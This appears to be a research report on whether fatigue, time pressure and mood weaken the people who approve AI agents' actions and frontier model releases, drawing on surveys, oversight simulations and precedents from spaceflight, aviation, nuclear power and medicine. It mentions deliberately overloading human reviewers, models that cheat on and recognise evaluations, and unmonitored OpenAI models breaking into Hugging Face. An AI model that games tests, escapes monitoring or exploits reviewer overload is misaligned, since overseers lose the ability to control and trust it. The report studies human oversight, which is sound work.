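Users report several reasons for checking less. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were tired or short of time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) more often described deciding to check less because the stakes seemed low, they had little time or they trusted the AI. Some did not notice at the time that they had stopped paying attention.

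*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers with more at stake did not review AI agents' actions more carefully. Of the 203 developers in the study, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems did so more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

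Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance. The data are self-reports from volunteers, and careful people may be quicker to admit a lapse. But the survey does not support the idea that developers who reduce scrutiny are mostly saving effort with good judgment.

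### The hungry judges

According to the theory of decision fatigue, making many decisions wears people down and pushes them towards the easiest option. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fell back on refusing parole because it kept things as they were.

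Critics soon pointed out that the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won less often whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then used simulations to show that judges planning their time sensibly could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would mostly hear cases likely to be refused at the end of a session.

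The size of the effect should have raised doubts. If hunger or a few hours of decisions could reduce a judge's approvals from 65% to almost nothing, similar collapses would be obvious in hospitals and offices before lunch. Large tests have also failed to support the theory. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly repeated an experiment on ego depletion, the related idea that self-control runs down with use, and found an effect close to zero. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of the effect in healthcare data.

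A company that plotted its approvers' refusals against the time of day could repeat the parole study's mistake. Engineers might schedule risky changes for the morning, when colleagues are available to help, and leave routine ones for the afternoon. Refusals would then become less common over the day even if nobody got tired. To find out whether approvers were scrutinizing requests less, the company would need to give them comparable requests at random times.

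Decision fatigue, if it is real, would push people toward the easiest option, which is not always to approve. A parole judge's easiest option is to refuse, but a developer's is to click yes when a prompt appears. An executive facing a launch date might also find it easier to approve, since they would have to explain a delay.

### Brain fry

A full day of supervising AI could be exhausting even if single decisions are barely tiring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. The researchers define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it at some point, and some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

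According to The Decoder, affected workers reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors than unaffected workers. Fortune reports that workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. But using AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks can reduce brain fry, so the strain may depend more on what people use AI for than on how much they use it.

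These figures are weak evidence that oversight impairs judgement. The researchers ran the survey once, in January 2026, and relied on workers to report their own mistakes, so someone who had stopped noticing errors would have reported none. The question about brain fry named AI as the cause, which left people to work out why they were tired, and someone who was overworked for other reasons could have blamed AI. BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the subject, though not obviously in this result.

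Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed the strain more closely, but only at one US technology company with 200 employees. Counts interviewed one of them, the doctoral student Xingqi Maggie Ye, about the eight months of fieldwork, during which Ye regularly watched people work and conducted more than 40 interviews. She found that AI intensified work. Employees took on tasks that would once have been someone else's, sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once.

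The employees often felt momentum while prompting, but looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and more stretched. An approver might therefore feel energetic and capable while strain builds up, and asking how they feel at the time could miss it. Ye warns that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors, but the published findings include no measurements of judgement or errors.

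Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, recognised the pattern in his own work. He often runs two or three projects in parallel, and after an hour or two he feels his mental energy for the day is almost gone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests a possible reason. Half of the developers in the study said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they had not written was among the most demanding. If agents take over the easier work, a developer may do less in total but spend more of the day on work that needs concentration.

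### A reviewer with limited attention

If reviewers do wear out, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, allows those below a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability that they catch a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

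r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by 0.02 until it reaches a floor of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at the fiftieth review and reaches the floor at the sixty-fifth.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions he had labelled himself. If the guard sends all of them to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, becomes steadily less reliable over the next 40, and misses 80% of the dangerous actions in the last 60. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, about 52% of them would get through. In Turan's simulation the figure is 57%, because the dangerous actions come somewhat later in the sequence.

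If the guard sends the reviewer only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores, 42% of the dangerous ones get through. The guard misses some dangerous actions, but the reviewer is still fairly reliable when checking the rest. If the guard sends a smaller share, its mistakes outweigh the benefit of a less tired reviewer. The best share to send depends on the reviewer's capacity.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if a person reviews everything |
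|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The same reasoning implies that someone could overload a reviewer on purpose.

Turan says he assumed the decline in reliability and did not measure it. Because the model lowers reliability with every extra review, its finding that too many reviews do harm is unsurprising. The model also has no breaks, so a reviewer who handles 125 actions in a week gets as tired as one who handles them in an afternoon. The test set is unusual because Turan chose many hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, including 52 that only needed a person's approval. Dangerous actions are much rarer in real work, and the low-prevalence effect, which the model leaves out, would probably make the reviewer miss a larger share of them.

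The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, a lower share than Turan's reviewer catches when most exhausted. If real approvers start at a similar rate, sending them fewer requests to keep them fresh would still let most dangerous commands through.

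## What is known about the people who test and approve frontier models?

Engineers build a frontier model, testers inside and outside the company look for dangerous abilities, advisers weigh the results, and one or two executives decide whether to release it. Most of the evidence about the condition of these people comes from journalists, who have mainly spoken to engineers and testers.

### Who recommends and who decides

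Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence first. It can recommend deployment, request further tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. If the chief executive's judgment is impaired by fatigue or stress, the advisers can warn against a release but cannot block it. The board can reverse the decision if it learns of the problem in time.

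These rules may change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve a model. Before they decide, the company usually asks trusted outsiders for informal comments on a Risk Report. Anthropic's policy requires a formal external review only in certain cases. That review normally begins around the time the board receives the approved report, and the reviewers have 30 days to comment. They could well catch an executive's mistake, but possibly only after the model is in use.

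The policy has detailed rules about some personal matters. For example, an external reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, controls should stop even a malicious chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. But neither the policy's sections on who decides nor OpenAI's rules on decision-making limit executives' working hours or require them to rest before a decision.

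According to Anthropic (2026), the company once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and found that the extra time, spent on elicitation (getting a model to show everything it can do), had improved them. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A longer interval may also give testers more rest, although that was not its stated purpose.

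OpenAI's framework also allows the Safety Advisory Group to fast-track a report if a severe risk develops quickly, while the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders. This is sensible, since harm could occur before a scheduled meeting. But it also means that people who have been working through the night could make some of the most serious decisions.

### Ninety-hour weeks

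In October 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that people at leading AI companies were working 80 to 100 hours a week. According to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, many researchers compared the situation to being at war. They said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but that they chose to work these hours. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said there seemed to be no natural stopping point.

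TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* summarises similar accounts that the BBC heard in August 2026. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major development pushes could last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. A former OpenAI technical employee, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and described regular crisis meetings and performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Neither company responded to the BBC's requests for comment.

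These accounts give working hours but not sleep. A person who works 90 hours a week has 78 left, or about 11 a day. The table shows the most sleep a person could get if meals, washing, travel and everything else took four or five hours a day.

| Hours worked per week | Sleep per night if everything else takes four hours a day | Sleep per night if everything else takes five hours a day |
|---|---|---|
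| 70 | 10.0 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 80 | 8.6 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 90 | 7.1 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 100 | 5.7 hours | 4.7 hours |

An 80-hour week leaves enough time for a normal night's sleep, but a 100-hour week almost certainly doesn't. At 90 hours, it depends on how people spend the rest of the day. Six hours a night for several weeks would be worrying, because in the experiment by Dinges's group, two weeks with six hours in bed impaired people about as much as one or two nights without sleep. But people who work very long weeks often overestimate their hours. If a reported 90-hour week was really 80 hours, the sleep estimate in the last column would rise from about six hours to seven and a half.

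People who work 13 hours a day would have little time to recover from mental fatigue, even if they slept enough. A sprint also puts a whole team on the same schedule, so colleagues who check one another's work could be impaired at the same time.

It is unclear how many people work such hours, because journalists tend to look for striking cases and employees with ordinary hours have little reason to contact them. It is even less clear whether the people who approve releases work these hours. PYMNTS mentions executives as well as researchers, but does not report which of them work the longest weeks or whether any of them decide on a release.

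### Strain and shortage of time among testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body outside the AI companies, tests frontier models. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several institute staff had taken leave or received professional counselling for psychological difficulties, according to *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are we making a monster?") in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). Four people familiar with the matter linked these difficulties to intense testing before new models were released and to how quickly AI was spreading and improving.

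"Several" people may be a small or a large share of the staff, and people in other demanding jobs also take leave for stress. The report also doesn't establish that anyone's tests suffered. Because people on leave aren't testing models, the greater concern may be the colleagues who take over their work, or those who are equally stressed but keep working.

Other outside testers complain mainly about a lack of time. Some told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had far less time than they used to for studying a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. The models have also become harder to test because they cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them.

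A tester with too little time may make the same mistakes as a tester in poor condition. In signal detection theory, if every test gives equally good and independent evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of tests. Four tests that each have a sensitivity of 1 give a combined sensitivity of 2, so a tester who has time for only one of them loses half the sensitivity. In the earlier example, the same fall from 2 to 1 raised misses from 16% to 50%. Real tests overlap, so skipping three of the four would usually reduce sensitivity by less than this, but sleep would not make up for the missing tests.

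Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers also have to stay on good terms with the companies, because the companies give access to their private models voluntarily. He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. Even a well-rested tester might hesitate to ask for another week if they worry about losing access. Since then, OpenAI has begun letting four outside organisations assess its work on site, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

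### Excitement and dread

The people who build and test frontier models describe different feelings about their work. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that his field was trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years" and working on the most interesting scientific question in the world. Sewak said that researchers had so many good ideas that they spent their free time exploring them. At the AI Security Institute, by contrast, the speed of progress was apparently one source of distress.

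Fear tends to make people somewhat more cautious, while excitement may make them less so. Even if these effects average out across an organisation, or in one person over several months, variation in the stopping threshold still does harm.

The approver in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1.0, misses 16% of dangerous cases and stops 16% of safe ones. Suppose that dread lowers the threshold to 0.5 on half of all days, and excitement raises it to 1.5 on the other half. On anxious days, the approver misses about 7% of dangerous cases and stops 31% of safe ones. On excited days, the approver misses 31% of dangerous cases and stops about 7% of safe ones. Both error rates average about 19%, which is higher than if the threshold had stayed at 1.0. These shifts are invented, and real ones might be much smaller.

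It may also matter how feelings differ by role. If testers are mostly anxious and builders mostly excited, the warnings and reassurances an executive has to interpret will reflect those moods. An executive who thinks the testers are always frightened might discount a warning that deserves attention.

Dread could also change who makes the judgement. If the most worried people resign or go on leave, the remaining staff may be less cautious on average, even if nobody has become less cautious. Research on sleep and mood in individuals would miss this effect. Worried people may instead be more likely to stay, because they think their work is important.

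### Sprinting from launch to launch

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes parts of the essay. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he thought the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and argued that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable.

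Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he worked at the company, but it is one person's opinion. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

The passages that Constantin quotes criticise the company's pace rather than the condition of its staff. Even a rested team could lack the time to check its work, and a company with excellent safeguards could have exhausted staff. Robinson wants AI companies to have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. These would help whether the person was tired, overexcited or simply wrong.

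The best-known case of a company failing to control its AI during a safety test is from mid-2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

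Somebody at OpenAI evidently underestimated how capable a dangerous model was. Pachocki did not name tired or euphoric engineers as a cause, and well-rested people also underestimate new models, especially when each one can do things that the last one couldn't. The breach is therefore evidence that staff can misjudge a model's abilities, but not that their condition was to blame.

OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system checks all of a model's output, is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and requires roughly 20% more computing. The rule covers models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, so the company could still leave a model unmonitored if it underestimated how capable that model was.

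### Decisions to hold a model back

Companies under the same pressure have also delayed or cancelled releases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and found it unexpectedly good at programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that the evaluations took place "over the past few days" and that OpenAI had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, the highest level in its framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary. By then the company had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment, and had put its largest training run on hold.

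The company took the cautious option, even though the decision was hurried and made late at night, when tired people might be expected to make mistakes. The framework may partly explain this, because it requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Once the experts could not rule out that level, the executives had a rule to follow and did not have to work out that night how much risk was acceptable, although they could still have argued about whether the evidence was strong enough.

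After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections against harmful cyber activity as significantly stronger. The company may have added good safeguards efficiently, or it may have hurried, and the dates alone don't show which.

About four weeks later, in the same week as Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Whatever condition the decision-makers were in, their decision is the best counterexample to the idea that people in a launch sprint will approve anything.

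However, a failed safety test is strong evidence of danger, and people can usually recognise strong evidence even when their judgement is impaired. In the signal detection example, an impression of danger of 3 exceeds both the neutral approver's threshold of 1.0 and the excited approver's threshold of 1.5. The approver's state changes the decision only when the impression falls between the two thresholds, as it might for a model that passes most of its tests but behaves oddly in a few. It would take a series of these borderline cases to show whether the same executives decide differently when tired or excited.

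*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. This decision hardly suggests that the company has become reckless, though an exhausted or overexcited executive could also have made it.

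Announcements like these give an incomplete picture, because they include only the dangers that a company's testers or executives noticed. The number of cancelled launches is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous ones go ahead.

### The few who sign

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the few people who approve frontier models, and he has written at length about their risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He thinks AI can bring enormous benefits and that stopping its development is neither feasible nor desirable. But he thinks companies must slow down at this stage, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

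One person can have both strong hopes and serious fears about the technology, and news of a model's progress might increase either. A long essay presents Amodei's considered opinions, but it cannot show how he felt on the day of a particular decision or how well he had slept. A chief executive also has an interest in appearing careful, and someone with cautious opinions can still overlook a problem when exhausted.

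No known study has measured the sleep, fatigue or mood of the people who make release decisions, the advisers at OpenAI or the experts who draft Anthropic's Risk Reports. Nor has any known study compared release decisions made on good days with those made on bad ones. Testers would be easier to study than executives because they produce far more work. A company could ask independent experts to look for errors in evaluation reports from sprints and from quieter weeks, without telling them which were which. If the sprint reports contained more errors, the cause could be lack of time rather than fatigue, so the company would also need to know how long the testers had worked and slept.

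For release decisions, even basic facts are hard to find, such as what time the executives decided, how long they had been awake and whether anyone suggested waiting until morning. Anthropic could collect some of this information through a review it already carries out. Under its policy, each Risk Report must cover certain decisions since the previous report to deploy models inside the company, including how people made them and whether they still seem reasonable. The policy does not require the report to describe the condition those people were in.

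## What have spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and medicine done about tired decision-makers?

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Investigators later reconstructed how much some of the managers involved had slept before the launch. The decision to launch is the closest well-documented precedent for a release decision, because a few managers had to weigh technical evidence of danger against a schedule and could have waited.

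### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets. In the cold, the rubber stiffened and could let hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the decision to launch hour by hour. At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January, managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, then learned that the night would be far colder than any conditions they had data for. In a teleconference that began at 5:45 p.m. and resumed with more people at about 8:45 p.m., they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, then withdrew the advice although their engineers still opposed the launch.

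The Commission's staff interviewed participants at Marshall, the NASA centre that managed the boosters, and Kennedy, the launch site. According to Appendix G of the Commission's report, because of the cancelled launch, certain key managers had either slept very little the night before the teleconference or got up so early that they had been awake and on duty for a long time. HuffPost, citing a 1988 report, gives a figure of two hours' sleep before a 1 a.m. start. A manager who kept that schedule without a nap would have been awake for almost 20 hours by 8:45 p.m.

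According to the appendix, irregular hours and lost sleep may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the teleconference. But the Commission "avoided drawing specific conclusions" about how work schedules had affected management judgement, and left NASA to evaluate the question. Its caution was reasonable, since nobody could observe the same managers making the same decision after a good night's sleep. Some later papers are less careful. *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* cites a report on the accident as naming lack of sleep as an important reason for the managers' error.

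A panel of sleep scientists also considered Challenger. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Decisions Between 1-4 A.M* (1988) reports that the panel found no cause-and-effect link between drowsiness and disaster, but thought it more than a coincidence that four major nuclear accidents had happened between 1 and 4 a.m. A list of night-time accidents is weak evidence without a comparison to daytime ones. The early-morning pattern also fits Challenger poorly, because the teleconference took place in the evening. If tiredness mattered there, long hours awake are a more likely cause than the body clock.

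Lost sleep can explain at most part of the decision. The interviews covered people at Marshall and Kennedy, but the managers who withdrew the advice worked for Thiokol in Utah. The senior NASA officials responsible for the launch could not have considered the engineers' objections even if fully rested, because Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, chose not to pass them on. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

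The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes how she set out to study misconduct but found that the apparent rule violations had followed NASA's own rules. When a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so somewhat worse damage later looked acceptable too. Before Challenger, the booster manager had waived a formal launch restriction for six flights in a row.

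Vaughan also blamed schedule and budget pressure, which made compromises on safety seem normal, and the loss of detail as reports moved up the hierarchy. Her explanation deserves more weight than the sleepless night because it accounts for years of decisions by many people. NASA repeated the pattern when it grew used to foam striking the shuttle before it lost Columbia in 2003.

The two explanations are compatible. The evidence that evening was ambiguous, partly because hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which made the link with cold look doubtful. Years of accepting O-ring damage may have made a clear warning seem borderline, and an approver's condition matters most in borderline cases.

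### The operators who pressed "Continue"

Fatigue's role is better documented in an incident three weeks earlier. During the countdown for another shuttle, console operators at Kennedy misread error messages from a faulty valve switch. They pressed "Continue" when they should have overridden the automatic sequence by hand. This opened other valves too early and drained 18,000 pounds (about eight tonnes) of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. No one noticed the loss until an engine temperature limit halted the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off.

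The operators had been at their consoles for eleven hours, on the third day of 12-hour night shifts. The incident report listed fatigue as a major factor, alongside a poorly designed display, inadequate training, poor communication and too few staff. Their mistake was much like a bad action approval, in which a tired person accepts the next step without understanding what it will do. The temperature limit worked however tired they were, although a launch team could have waived it.

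The staff who prepared the shuttles often worked very long weeks. Their employers limited overtime to 20 hours a week unless a director approved more. Over 14 weeks around the time of the accident, employees of the contractor Lockheed exceeded that limit 2,512 times. Managers described typical overtime as equivalent to a six-day week, but that average included people who worked no overtime. One team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in four successive weeks. Kennedy Space Center recorded overtime for its accounts but had no system for checking whether it was safe. The Commission nevertheless concluded that work at the launch site had not contributed to the accident.

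Thiokol's limit on consecutive working days may have worked better. The company required a vice president's approval for more than 13 working days in a row, and in a sample of its busiest workers, runs of more than 12 days were much rarer than shorter ones. A limit may be more effective when only someone well outside the team can waive it.

### Limits on hours

NASA now has stricter rules. Employees in critical positions may work up to 12 hours a day and 60 hours a week, or 16 hours a day in an emergency with approval (Gregory, 2020, *Work Scheduling and Fatigue Management*).

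The limits for US airline pilots, in Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, also take account of the body clock. They cap the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until the last flight ends. In eCFR's (the government's online code of regulations) *Table B to Part 117*, the cap is 9 hours for a pilot who starts between midnight and 4 a.m., and 14 hours for one who starts between 7 a.m. and noon and makes only one or two flights. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* adds limits of 100 hours of flying in any 28 days and 1,000 in any 365. Pilots must have at least ten hours' rest before a duty period, with an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep.

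A pilot can sleep badly even during a generous rest period, so the rules also require a judgement about each pilot's fitness to fly. The fitness-for-duty rule (*§ 117.5*, as copied by CustomsMobile) requires pilots to report rested and bars an airline from using a pilot who has reported being too tired to fly safely. The FAA, the aviation regulator, requires each pilot to sign a statement of fitness before a flight. It chose not to set a separate fitness standard for night flights because people respond to fatigue differently. But a pilot may sign the statement in good faith without noticing how much several nights of too little sleep have impaired them.

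Nuclear power plants have some of the most detailed rules. According to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they began as guidelines in 1982 and became binding limits in 2008. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* limits plant staff with certain safety duties to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. It also normally requires a ten-hour break between work periods and a 34-hour break in every nine days. A 90-hour week, which some AI company employees have described working, would exceed the weekly limit by 18 hours.

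The plant must also either give staff a minimum number of days off or keep their average at or below 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. The length of this period determines how long staff can work above the average. Six weeks at 54 hours is 324 hours, which a person could work in four and a half 72-hour weeks. According to the Federal Register (2011), the nuclear industry had asked for an average over a calendar quarter instead. Thirteen weeks at 54 hours is 702 hours, enough for almost ten 72-hour weeks. An AI company that limited only the average hours over a quarter could comply while its staff worked long hours for an entire launch sprint.

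The rules are looser during an outage, when a reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs and the plant has the most work to do. For the first 60 days, the average does not apply and staff need fewer days off, but the limit of 72 hours a week remains. The regulator has also granted temporary exemptions. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* describes one that allowed the Palisades plant to use the outage limits for up to 60 days from 6 January 2026.

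A plant must follow a stricter procedure to let one person exceed the limits. A supervisor must assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant must record why the waiver was necessary. Each year the plant must review everyone who received more than one waiver. The supervisor's assessment could still be wrong, but the records show how often the plant made exceptions.

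Workers who are within the limits can also declare themselves too tired to work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* gives the example of someone who was up at night with a sick child. The rule protects these workers from reprisals because the regulator found in 2002 that some workers had to work while impaired or lost their jobs for refusing.

### Fatigue risk management

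Fixed limits treat everyone on a given schedule alike, so they can forbid a safe schedule or allow a tiring one. A fatigue risk management system instead uses evidence from a particular operation. An airline might predict from its timetable which crews will be most tired, have them log their sleep and take reaction tests, and collect their reports of fatigue. It would then compare this information with incidents and change the schedules that cause problems.

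Airlines can exceed the usual limits if the FAA approves their use of a fatigue risk management system. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Fatigue risk management system* requires the system to protect against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the fixed rules do. The airline must have a fatigue policy, training, fatigue reporting, flight crew monitoring, incident reporting and a performance evaluation.

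Accidents are far too rare for an airline to use them to compare two schedules, so it has to measure substitutes such as sleep, reaction times and minor errors. It also depends on honest reports, which crews have little reason to make if they expect punishment. Gregory considers these systems relevant to any safety-critical operation that runs around the clock. That could include the work of teams that monitor AI models, but not a decision that a company makes a few times a year.

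### Checking the person as well as the schedule

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, continually assesses people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons, large quantities of weapons-grade material or certain information about how to defeat their protection. Every year, participants have a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation, a management evaluation and a security review. They also take random drug and alcohol tests.

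Between reviews, participants must report concerns about their own reliability or a colleague's. A supervisor with a safety or security concern can remove someone from these duties immediately while the department investigates. The removal is a precaution rather than a finding against the person, and it does not in itself reduce their pay. People are presumably more willing to admit a problem when the immediate consequence is only a change of duties.

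The programme is better at detecting problems that last for weeks or years, such as heavy drinking or serious depression, than at detecting the effects of one night of too little sleep. It probably makes some dangerous errors less likely, but no known trial has compared similar facilities with and without it.

### Whether the rules reach senior managers

Most executives fall outside the duties that these rules cover, though none of the rules exempts them by name. The aviation rules are a partial exception. Part 117 covers flight crews in passenger operations, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 117.1*, and the captain is a crew member who also helps authorise the flight. Airline dispatchers, who share that responsibility on scheduled flights, have a separate limit, normally ten consecutive hours of duty, but the executives who approve a new route have none.

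The nuclear limits cover people who operate or maintain equipment important to safety, those who direct this work on site, and guards and certain emergency staff. They therefore apply to a shift manager in the control room but not to a vice president who approves a restart from head office, unless the vice president also performs one of those duties. The Human Reliability Program likewise selects positions mainly by what they give access to, although the department can add others that could seriously harm national security.

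The 1988 panel of sleep scientists wanted limits on working hours for decision-makers as well as equipment operators. Regulators concentrated on operators, perhaps because a pilot or reactor operator has to respond to an emergency immediately, while an executive can usually wait. So running AI laboratories like nuclear plants, as the former OpenAI employee David Robinson proposes, would not automatically limit a chief executive's hours.

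### What happened when hospitals changed doctors' shifts

Rules about rest don't guarantee enough sleep. *Sleep, time, and space*, a 2022 review, found that truck drivers, astronauts and pilots with early take-offs commonly slept less than seven hours, even though trucking and aviation both have mandatory breaks. It is even harder to show that such rules prevent accidents. Gregory cites an analysis in which fatigue was a cause, a contributing factor or a finding in 20% of 182 US accident investigations from 2001 to 2012. That suggests fatigue matters, but not that limiting hours reduces it enough to prevent accidents.

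The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared schedules directly. In the United States, doctors in training have traditionally worked some shifts of 24 hours or more. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared two schedules for first-year trainees at a Boston hospital. The shorter schedule eliminated shifts of 24 hours or more and cut the working week from about 80 hours to about 60. Observers followed the doctors, and reviewers who did not know the schedule classified the errors. The doctors made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule.

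Larger trials then tested how to arrange the hours. The FIRST trial (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to either standard shift limits or a flexible policy that allowed longer shifts. The iCOMPARE trial (Silber and colleagues, 2019) did much the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. In both trials, patients did about equally well under the two policies.

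The ROSTERS trial, by Landrigan and colleagues (2020), was closer in design to the 2004 study. Six paediatric intensive care units tried two schedules in random order, one with shifts of up to 16 hours and one with shifts of 24 hours or more. This time the doctors made serious errors more often on the schedule with shorter shifts.

| Trial | What it measured | Shorter or standard shifts | Longer or flexible shifts |
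|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues, 2004 | Serious errors by first-year doctors per 1,000 patient-days | 100.1 | 136.0 |
| FIRST | Patients who died or had serious complications | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| iCOMPARE | Patients who died within 30 days | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| ROSTERS | Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 97.1 | 79.0 |

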